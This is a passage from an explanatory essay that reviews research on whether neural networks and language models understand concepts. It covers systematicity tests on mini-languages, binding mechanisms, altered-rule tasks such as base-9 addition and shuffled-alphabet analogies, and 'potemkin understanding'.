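| fep | repeat the circle before it three times |
| blicket | put the circle before it on both sides of the circle after it |
| kiki | swap what comes before it with what comes after it |

Nobody tells the participants these rules. They see examples, such as "dax fep" with three red circles, "wif blicket dax" with green, red, green, and "dax kiki lug" with blue, red. "Zup" appears only on its own, like "jump" in SCAN. A participant might then have to translate

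dax blicket zup kiki zup fep

The examples show that "kiki" applies last. The phrase to its left, "dax blicket zup", gives red, yellow, red, and the phrase to its right, "zup fep", gives three yellows. Swapping the two results gives yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red.

After seeing 14 examples, 25 people got 80.7% of such answers right, and 72.5% of those longer than any answer in the examples. Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time even for answers of two circles. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as giving one circle for each word.

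The network was a small standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 mini-languages, each with its own rules and word meanings. For each language it received the examples and the query together as one input, and its weights stayed fixed during the test. Because "fep" meant different things in different languages, the network could not succeed by memorising its meaning and had to learn how to work it out from the examples.

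The best network got every answer right when its most probable response was used. When the experimenters sampled its responses instead, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human figure, and made some of the same kinds of mistake as people. This resemblance is less impressive because the training answers included human-like mistakes at about the rate people had made them. But the method also worked on SCAN, which involved no human data, reducing errors in the jump test from 99.27% to 0.22%.

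Lake and Baroni concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They admitted that the method does not automatically extend to concepts unlike those in the training languages. The network also got all of SCAN's longer sequences wrong. Lake and Baroni regard this as a failure of productivity, the ability to produce and understand ever more complex expressions, and they consider productivity largely distinct from systematicity.

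### Yellow circles and ninefold repetition

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the published network that had trained only on correct answers and had been reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the study examples but generated 100 new query strings, and tried each one with every assignment of words and colours. The network got 51 strings right every time, 24 right some of the time, and 25 wrong every time.

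The network had trouble with a string of the same form as "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". It had succeeded with "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which differs by one word. But that success doesn't show whether the network applied "kiki" last, as intended, or "blicket" last, because the answer is six yellow circles either way. With "dax" as the first word, the network gave the intended answer for only 46% of the possible assignments. For another 24%, its answer could be the result of applying "blicket" last.

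Accuracy also depended on which colour the held-out word meant, which should not matter. It was 62% for green but only 16% for yellow. Lake suggested in correspondence that the fixed order of the study examples might be the cause. Shuffling them raised accuracy on this string to 64%, but a large gap between colours remained, with 76% for red and 41% for yellow. Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply beyond this suggestion.

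The network also had trouble with new rules. In training, a rule could repeat a circle between two and eight times. The network could not learn a word that meant "repeat nine times", or one that meant "repeat once", which only requires leaving the circle as it is. It had never produced an answer as long as nine required, which partly explains that failure but not the failure at one. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any rules of length four. Although its training included three and five, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, a problem that people seem unlikely to have.

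Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) separately re-tested the network in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* and found that it sometimes confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". They also questioned how new the original test languages were. Lake and Baroni had counted a language as new if its full set of rules differed from every set in training. When Woydt and colleagues ignored the particular words and colours, they found that 179 of 200 validation languages used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. The network could have memorised these combinations and used the examples only to match each word to an operation.

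That would still be more than a table of answers, because the network has to identify the operations from the examples. But the new strings and the colour differences show that it does not apply them consistently, even within the narrow domain it trained on. The failures with new rules mostly confirm a limit that Lake and Baroni already acknowledged.

Large language models can have these problems too, even though they have practised so many tasks. In Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests, GPT-4 got 58% of the mini-language answers right, less than the human participants did. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models can solve far harder problems, so we can infer little about them from this result.

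### Who chases whom

A language model that distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" must record more than which words occur. If it represented each word by a list of numbers and just added up the lists, both sentences would get the same total. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Paul Smolensky, who took Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument seriously but rejected their pessimism, proposed a solution. Each word gets a list f, and each role, such as subject or object, gets a list r. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives a grid, written f ⊗ r, and the grids for all the words add up to a representation of the sentence:

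E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

W and b reshape the result without losing the pairing of words and roles. For a tiny example, leave W, b and the verb aside, and let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" (0, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Adding the words alone gives (1, 1) for both sentences, but the grids differ:

| Sentence | Cats as subject | Cats as object | Dogs as subject | Dogs as object |
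|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dogs chase cats | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Smolensky offered this as a way to design networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, examines whether ordinary networks develop something like it through training. The researchers fitted the formula to activations in seven language models, then replaced the activations with the formula's output, and the models' behaviour remained largely the same. They could also move a word from one role to another. After they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

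They also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked on sentences where "scientist" was the subject. This would be surprising if the model had an unrelated code for every pairing of word and role. The test also gives some protection against overfitted maps, which can make an untrained network appear to implement an algorithm. But the language model itself had surely been trained on many sentences with "scientist" as the subject, so the result shows that it encodes pairings in a uniform way, not that it could handle a pairing absent from its training data.

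Other researchers have looked for the circuits that do the binding. Millière and Buckner summarise work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models attach matching tags to an entity and its attribute. If a text says that Ann has a cup and Bill has a spoon, the model can add one tag to "Ann" and "cup" and another to "Bill" and "spoon". Wu and colleagues found that a transformer trained on an artificial task had developed circuits for variable binding, which means temporarily linking a name to a value, as when a program sets x to 5. These circuits used the network's activations as a memory with addresses. Tang and colleagues found that some parts of a transformer passed on the positions of words and others fetched the items that a function applied to.

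Such mechanisms can explain why a model that can answer a question about Ann's cup can also answer one about Bill's spoon, which a list of stored answers could not do. Fodor and Pylyshyn might reply that these networks merely implement symbols. This matters for a theory of the mind, but for a model to understand a sentence, it seems enough that it has the structure, whether we describe that structure in terms of symbols or of a network. The harder demand is that a model with one of these abilities must also have the other. Nothing about transformers in general ensures this, and Wold and colleagues' results suggest that the same network may or may not become systematic depending on its training data. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore think that current networks don't meet the original challenge. But understanding may not require such a guarantee. If a child becomes able to recombine words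 only after a lot of practice, we don't usually deny that she understands them afterwards.

### One cause behind many answers

The philosopher Martin Davies worked out in 1990 what a network would need in order to have tacit knowledge of a rule, meaning knowledge that guides behaviour without being written down anywhere in the system. Behaving in accordance with the rule is not enough, because several rules may fit the same behaviour. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains his three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

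- The network's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- A single internal cause accounts for all the answers that share a pattern, such as those that depend on the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris. Davies calls this causal systematicity.
- Inputs about the Eiffel Tower have a common feature that brings this cause into play.

An intervention can distinguish this network from one that has memorised each sentence. Changing the common cause should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower and leave answers about the Brandenburg Gate unchanged, whereas changing one memorised entry affects only one answer. Similarly, in the four-sentence language, if one component handles "a" wherever it occurs, disabling it should disrupt aRa, aRb and bRa but not bRb. If the network had memorised the sentences as a list, it could lose any one of them without losing the others.

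Davies thought that networks with distributed activity would fail the third condition, because the pattern for a word changes with its context. The activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so they may share no feature that could trigger a common cause. Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. In language models, inputs with similar meanings have similar activations, which may be enough for the same mechanism to process them.

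Budding's main evidence is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited weights in one layer of the language model GPT-J to change facts it gave, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The new answer usually carried over to paraphrases of the question, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if the answers to the different paraphrases had a common cause, and Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. However, Hase and colleagues later found that edits away from where the fact seemed to be stored could work about equally well. A successful edit may therefore override the original mechanism instead of altering it, in which case it does not show that the original answers had a common cause.

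Even if they did, it is controversial whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the ordinary sense. People follow grammatical rules that they lack the concepts to state. Evans thought such states differ from beliefs because they serve only a narrow purpose, such as forming sentences, while a belief can serve any number of purposes. A common cause for all the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower would satisfy Davies, but the model might still not meet the generality constraint, which requires it to be able to combine the idea of the tower with everything else it can think about.

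### Mistakes that people make

The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment answered wrongly about one time in five. If understanding required perfect systematicity, they would not have understood the mini-language either. Lake and Baroni conclude that people are not purely algebraic machines and that we should compare networks with actual human behaviour. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that meta-trained networks, like people, recombine rules better when related examples come in blocks than when they are mixed together.

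The usual reply distinguishes competence, an underlying ability, from performance, its use on a particular occasion. Someone who has had a bad experience with a person named Bill may stumble over a sentence about him without lacking the ability to understand it. An earlier psychological study, *Systematicity*, found strong evidence that people can generalise from structure alone. Two widely used kinds of network did not do this as well.

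Networks can also have an ability that doesn't show in their answers, as when the small transformer had learned the rule for modular addition but still got most new sums wrong. Lake and Baroni's network might likewise have a general ability to recombine words, with something else interfering when the missing colour is yellow. But researchers found the addition rule by looking inside the transformer, and the re-tests of the mini-language network examined only its answers. Without internal evidence, hidden competence could be used to excuse any failure. The explanation is also harder to defend because Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version meant to represent competence, which was trained on data without human-like mistakes.

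The pattern of mistakes can help here. Woydt and colleagues argue that a learner who misreads a rule but applies the misreading every time is still systematic. Someone who always applied "blicket" last would get many answers wrong, but we could still say what she took the word to mean. By this standard, the network's worst errors are those that vary with the colours. In one of their examples, the network grouped the words one way for most colours and another way for a few, although the colours have nothing to do with the grammar.

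The comparison with people is incomplete because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new strings, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. Some of the 25 strings that the network always got wrong might be hard for people too, but it would be strange if people did much worse with yellow circles than with green ones.

An ordinary computer program of a few dozen lines could translate every string in the mini-language correctly, and its structure would explain why. It would meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard without understanding what yellow is, partly because it has only seven words to combine. The generality constraint becomes more demanding as a system acquires more concepts, since each new one has to combine with all the others. A language model with words for almost everything therefore has far more combinations to get right than the program does.

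## Familiar tasks under changed rules

The mini-languages tested whether a network could rearrange known words while the rules stayed the same. Researchers can also test whether a model can work out what happens when the circumstances or the rules change. As Chen and colleagues explain, the philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who understands a system can say which other parts a change in one part would affect, and how. For example, someone who knows why an object falls 19.6 metres in two seconds on Earth can work out that it would fall only about 3.2 metres in that time on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, which she could not do from a table of distances measured on Earth alone.

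### Three tests with one name

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for at least three different tests. The table applies each of them to the sum 45 + 38.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| What-if question | How would the answer change if the first number were 46? |
| Altered rule | What is 45 + 38 in base 9? |
| Altered internal state | If a researcher replaces the activations for 45 with those for 46, does the model's answer change from 83 to 84? |

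Woodward's criterion is about what-if questions. Working under an altered rule takes more than knowing what would change, because the model has to carry out a whole procedure. A researcher can alter a model's internal state, as in an interchange intervention, without the model being able to answer any question about the alternative. For example, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes an experiment with letter puzzles. One rule moves the last letter forward in the alphabet, so b c d becomes b c e, and another moves the first letter back, so b c d becomes a c d. The experimenters moved activations between prompts with the same starting letters but different rules, to find the parts of the network that carry the rule.

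Recent models often answer what-if questions well when the question includes all the facts they need. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a hidden number and has returned 12 for an input of 3. To say what it would have returned for 5, one must first infer that the hidden number is 4. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares such questions with versions that reveal the hidden value. OpenAI's o4-mini and the open model QwQ-32B were almost perfect when given the value, but got less than half right when they had to infer it. Since the inference is an extra step, these failures do not show that the models misunderstood how the output depends on the input.

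*How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) reports similar results. A drug works through a chain of effects in the body, and models found it harder to reason about a change in the middle of the chain than about a change to the link involving the drug itself. They did worst when they also had to recall the chain.

*The Path Not Taken* (2026) reports that many models could either predict how a program would run or find an input that would make it run differently, but not both. A model that can change an outcome it cannot predict may be relying on a rule of thumb about which changes tend to matter.

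### Adding in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) popularised testing models on familiar tasks with altered rules. It describes a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an output y in a world w. An ordinary test uses new inputs in the usual world, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the world, for example by using a different base for arithmetic. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about equally well in both worlds if the two versions are equally hard.

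In base 10, the second digit from the right counts tens. In base 9 it counts nines, and there is no digit 9.

| Step | 45 + 38 in base 10 | 45 + 38 in base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the units | 5 + 8 is thirteen: one ten and 3 | 5 + 8 is thirteen: one nine and 4 |
| Write and carry | write 3, carry 1 | write 4, carry 1 |
| Add the next column | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| Answer | 83 | 84 |

The procedure is the same in both bases except for when to carry. A sum without a carry, such as 23 + 14, has the same digits in both, so it cannot show whether a model is applying the new base.

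A model might fail only because it ignored the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that also depends on the rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). They tested four models on eleven tasks. The table gives some results for GPT-4, the best of the four, when it was told to think step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check |
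|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops trade places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | the compass turns by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Logical deduction | premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

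GPT-4 scored close to the 50% that guessing would give on the chess task, so it showed almost none of its usual ability there. It still showed considerable ability in base 9, where random guesses would nearly always be wrong. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They also found that models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the altered ones, which suggests that some of what they had learned transferred.

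Accuracy depended heavily on how common the rule was. When GPT-4 answered without writing out its steps, it got 82% of sums right in base 8 but only 23% in base 9. Base 9 is hardly more difficult, but programmers often use base 8, so GPT-4 had probably seen base 8 much more often. Putting sixteen worked examples in the prompt also raised its accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%. That improvement is hard to explain if GPT-4 had only a table of sums in base 10.

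### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A longer dispute concerns puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised to study analogy. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people say i j k m. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than students on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it had learned to reason by analogy.

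Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that the model was reciting its training data, so they gave it puzzles in invented alphabets. In one that begins x y l k w b f z, moving the last letter of x y l k forward by one place gives x y l w. The puzzle works the same way as before, but the familiar order of the letters no longer helps.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison with 263 people and three GPT models. They shuffled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a list of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people got 75% right across all alphabets and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse as the alphabets became stranger. On puzzles with one further complication, such as a string in reverse order, people got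 36% right and GPT-4 got 27%. On these harder puzzles, people also did worse with the symbols.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, where they attributed the models' errors to trouble with counting. Working out how far apart two letters are in a shuffled alphabet requires finding their positions in a list, which language models of the time did badly. GPT-4 gave the correct distance between two letters in only 10.8% of cases. It solved 21.7% of the puzzles, well below the human score. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, and it used the code only to look up the letters' positions. When the experimenters told this version not to use code, its score dropped to 22.5%.

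This is good evidence that counting caused many of the failures. It is less convincing for Lewis and Mitchell's simplest puzzles, many of which require only the next or previous letter. The models could usually name that letter when asked directly. They might still have had trouble recognising the relation when nobody pointed it out.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments does not seem to involve this kind of counting. It used grids of digits with one missing entry, which the solver has to work out from the pattern in the rows and columns. Webb and colleagues had always left the bottom-right cell empty. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions. A model trained to continue text may be better at filling a gap at the end than one in the middle,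 but the gap's position would not matter to a person who had grasped the pattern. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on the accuracy of either GPT-4 or people.

The version with code turned the letters into numbers, so one might object that it made the altered puzzles familiar again instead of really solving them. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 came up with this approach by itself. But their result concerns GPT-4 together with a tool, so one could still argue that GPT-4 alone lacked a skill it needed.

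### Which drops have disappeared?

The strongest evidence of progress comes from computer programs. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models programs in a simplified version of C, along with a full set of rules for running them. The models had to predict the final values of the variables. In one condition, familiar operators exchanged meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition. In another, symbols from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators without changing what the programs did. In a separate check, most models matched the formal rules to plain English descriptions almost perfectly.

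| Model and programs | Usual rules | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, short programs | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| o3-mini, short programs | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini, short programs | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short programs | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long programs | 69% | 26% | 49% |

Changing the rules barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance on short programs, typically about 20 lines long. With a second way of writing the rules, its score fell from 99% to 98%. The drops of 2023 therefore did not show a permanent limit of language models.

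The drop returned on long computer-generated programs, which typically had about 800 lines. Longer runs give the model more chances to make a mistake, which explains part of the drop. These programs took roughly ten times as many steps as the short ones, so if Gemini had kept making extra mistakes at the same rate per step, its score would have fallen from 69% to about 50%. It fell to 26% with one way of writing the rules and 39% with the other. This calculation is rough, because the long programs were also more complicated, but it suggests that the model had more trouble following the new rules when it had a lot else to track.

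Progress has been uneven in other areas. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after he arrived. Nine models answered without extended reasoning.

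| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% |
| People | 51% | 81% |

In nine out of ten wrong answers to the altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as if it still contained a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest. The more closely a model's completion matched the original text, the more likely the model was to get the original riddle right and the altered version wrong. But a model can memorize a riddle and still solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini's score fell 10 points on the altered versions and Claude's fell 63.

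The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the experimenters excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and those people might also have missed the change. The models may also have treated the change as a misprint and answered the riddle the writer seemed to intend, which would often be helpful in ordinary conversation.

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) reports that most of the image generators it tested scored low when they had to draw simple scenes under altered physical rules, such as gravity that pulls to the left. Models that followed the ordinary rules better often did better with the altered ones too, so some of the failures may have little to do with the alteration.

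### What a lower score can mean

People also reason less accurately when the content is unfamiliar or hard to believe. For example, they are more likely to reject the valid argument "all mammals can fly, whales are mammals, therefore whales can fly" than an argument with the same form and a sensible conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect. Lampinen and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*) compared people and language models on three kinds of logical problem. Both were generally more accurate about realistic situations than about arbitrary ones or ones that contradicted common beliefs. Since people show the same effect, GPT-4's fall from 99% to 83% on strange premises is weak evidence that it didn't understand logic.

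This defence does not apply to every unfamiliar task, because people coped with every alphabet in Lewis and Mitchell's simplest puzzles. Wu and colleagues did not test people. They suggested that people could master the altered tasks with enough time, but an adult who has never used a number base other than ten might do badly at first.

The altered task may also be harder in itself. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. A musician who plays a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual one and then shift every note, which adds a step. The riddles avoid this problem because people found the altered versions easier. The programs with new symbols also avoid it because they run exactly as before.

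Different causes should leave different traces:

| Cause of the drop | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The altered task is harder | People do worse too, and the model does equally badly on familiar tasks of the same difficulty |
| The model lacks a skill such as counting | A tool that supplies only this skill restores the score |
| The familiar rule interferes | Wrong answers are often the right answers under the familiar rule |
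| The model has learned only the familiar case | Worked examples, tools and extra time hardly help |

Mistakes are especially informative here. Suppose a model is asked to add 45 and 38 in base 9. An answer of 83 probably means that it added in base 10, and 74 probably means that it didn't carry. An answer of 102 would suggest that it treated both numbers as base 10, added them and converted the total to base 9. Only 74 and 102 show any sign that the model applied base 9 at all, but all three answers lower an accuracy score equally.

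By these standards, the failures with exchanged operators look mostly like interference. When one Qwen model wrote out its steps, its score rose from 29% to 77% under the usual rules and from 12% to 56% with new symbols, but only from 4% to 8% when the operators exchanged meanings. Writing out the steps helped the model with the difficulty of the programs but not with interference from the old meanings. However, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) found that new symbols lowered open models' scores more than exchanged meanings did in a related task, with typical drops of 32 and 19 points, so interference is not always the main problem.

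A model that fails because of interference may still understand the familiar task. People take longer to name the ink colour of the word "red" when it is printed in blue, though they know what both words mean. With care, they can override the habit of reading the word. If a model keeps applying the old rule after plenty of time and several reminders, there is less reason to think it understands the new one.

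Which concept we are testing also matters. Base 9 changes how we write numbers, but not what happens when we put 41 apples together with 35. A model that can add only in base 10 may understand addition but not place value, the principle that a digit's position determines what it counts.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Wu and colleagues published their tasks in 2023, so later models may have been trained on them, and base 9 was not a new idea even then. A better test would use a rule invented after the model's training ended, then change that rule several times. Millière and Buckner describe the sceptical view that models succeed only on cases close to their training examples. That view would be difficult to maintain if a model could follow each new rule, even when it was far from common practice.

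Such a model might still do the addition in base 10, which it already knows. To add 45 and 38 in base 9, it could convert them to 41 and 35, add these to get 76, and convert the result back to 84. It would not have learned to add directly in base 9, but it could work out what the answer would be under a different rule, and that seems to be enough to meet Woodward's criterion.

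## Concepts a model can define but not apply

In 2023, GPT-4 could usually give the number that comes after 18 in base 9, but it got most base-9 sums wrong. A person who had just learned about number bases might do the same. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap with far more familiar concepts such as rhyme. GPT-4o could explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when the researchers gave it a four-line poem with a blank in the third line, where the missing word had to rhyme with "out", it chose "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

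"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" uses the term "potemkin understanding" for the ability to explain a concept without being able to use it, after the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. If models can have this kind of understanding, a good exam result may be much weaker evidence of real understanding in a model than in a person.

### Why exams work for people

A few questions are usually enough to find out whether a student knows what a haiku is, even though nobody can check her opinion of every possible poem. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get all her haikus wrong in the same way.

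To make this precise, let X be all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible haikus. An interpretation is a function f that gives each item in X the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

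In other words, a person who gets all the questions in S right must have the correct interpretation. The table gives an invented example.

| Interpretation of "haiku" | 5-7-5 syllables, about a frog | 5-8-5 syllables, about a frog | 5-7-5 syllables, about a car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | valid | invalid | valid |
| 5-8-5 | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Any three lines | valid | valid | valid |
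| 5-7-5, but only with an animal | valid | invalid | invalid |

If people only ever have one of the first three interpretations, the middle poem is a keystone on its own, because only people with the correct interpretation reject it. A model with the strange rule in the last row would also reject it and so pass the test, but it would get the poem about the car park wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a potemkin.

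"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways, so that F_l, the set of interpretations models might have, equals F_h, the set people might have. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. Models can misinterpret a concept in ways people never would, as long as each misinterpretation leads to at least one wrong answer on the exam. In the example, adding the poem about the car park would ensure this. The argument does show that we can't assume it of an exam written with human mistakes in mind.

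### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The dataset has 3,159 labelled data points. Each model first had to define the concept and then do three kinds of task with it:

- Classifying: deciding whether something is an example of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting.
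- Generating: producing an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- Editing: changing something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku.

The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the definition was correct, the failure rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first of these figures is on a different scale from the other two. Since a model that guesses will get half of all yes-or-no questions right, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate:

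classification failure rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

Doubling the error rate gives guessing a score of 1 and perfect answers a score of 0, so a rate of 0.55 means that the models got about 27% of the questions wrong. (In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and colleagues give an overall rate of 0.44, but their rates for the individual models average 0.55.) *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. It then mistakenly halves all three rates, including the 40% failure rates on the generating and editing tasks, which had not been doubled.

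The results look quite different when split by domain. These are averages over the seven models, with the doubling removed:

| Domain | Classifying wrong | Generating wrong | Editing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were better at recognising examples from game theory than from any other domain, but worse at producing them. The reverse was true for psychological biases. If the models simply lacked the concepts in one domain, we would expect them to do badly at all three tasks there.

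### A missing concept or poor execution?

The game theory tasks suggest one reason for this. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, players choose their actions at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing strategy. One task was to invent a game in which a player should take the first action with a particular probability. Suppose this probability is 0.3 for Player 1. The model then has to choose payoffs that make Player 2's two actions equally good. If Player 2's first action pays 9 or 1, depending on what Player 1 does, the second could pay 2 or 4:

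0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.4

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4

Player 1's own payoffs must also be consistent with the equilibrium. A student who knew exactly what an equilibrium is could still get this wrong without pen and paper. But a student who adjusted only Player 1's payoffs would have misunderstood something about equilibria, so we would need to see the wrong answers to tell whether the student miscalculated or misunderstood the concept.

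The trouble with the biases may come partly from the answer key. Whether a worried post about a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism" is a matter of judgement, and in the study three psychologists decided it by majority vote. It would be useful to know how often one psychologist disagreed with the other two, because a model that disagreed with the majority equally often could hardly be said to lack the concept. The study has no human baseline for any of its tasks, a complaint also made in the forum critique. But it does include examples of errors that Mancoridis and colleagues think people who understood the concept would not make.

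Neither excuse applies to GPT-4o's rhyme. It explained the scheme correctly and judged correctly that the words didn't rhyme, so it seems to have had the competence and failed in performance. The results give no sign that the models only needed to reason more before answering. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failed 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, failed 38% and 36%. The samples were small, though, with only 32 generating tasks per model.

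*Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) gives a newer example from chemistry. A model correctly identified the substances in a picture of a reaction but wrongly called the reaction a neutralisation. It could define neutralisation, but the definition didn't fit the reaction in the picture. The model had classified the reaction by checking whether the elements and their quantities changed. This looks less like a slip than GPT-4o's rhyme does, because neither changes in any balanced equation, so the method could not have worked for any reaction.

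### People who can state Newton's third law

The study treats a correct definition as a keystone, on the grounds that people who can clearly define a haiku understand haikus. This may be true of haikus, but it is false of many other concepts. Newton's third law says that when two things push on each other, the forces are equal and opposite. The physicist David Hestenes reported in 1998 that nearly 80% of students in introductory college physics could state this law at the start of the course, but fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. The test used everyday situations, such as a truck hitting a small car, where many people think the truck exerts the greater force.

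Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, concluded that ordinary teaching had forced students to get by on "rote memorization of isolated fragments". Zahopoulos (2016), in *Newton's Third Law of Motion*, gave that paper's test to graduate engineering students and found that even they had trouble with the law. So people can also know a correct definition and be unable to apply it.

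This counts more against using definitions as keystones than against the idea of a keystone. The students' mistakes follow a pattern, as the theory predicts, and we can detect it by asking about the truck but not by asking them to state the law. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that we might not trust a student who can define the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times, and in a simulation they required several correct classifications as well as a definition. The models then did only modestly better on further questions. But a model had to answer ten more questions correctly to count as understanding a concept, and one that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

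Asking for an explanation is still a sensible way to test people. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that we care whether someone understands a subject because understanding tends to make people reliable in new situations, and that asking for an explanation is a quick way to check. It also mentions asking what would happen if things were different, and setting an especially hard case. A teacher who used all three would soon notice a student who had only memorised the definition. For models, we would first have to find out how well a good explanation predicts anything else, just as we would with a bar examination score.

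A gap between defining and applying can also be a normal stage of learning. In *Inflexible Knowledge*, a column published by the American Federation of Teachers, the psychologist Daniel Willingham describes knowledge that looks like rote learning but isn't, and says it seems to be an unavoidable step towards expertise. This fits experiments on concept learning, in which students who had studied examples were much better at classifying new ones than students who had studied only definitions. A language model is harder to see as a beginner in this sense, since it has read far more haikus than any student.

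### Models as judges of their own examples

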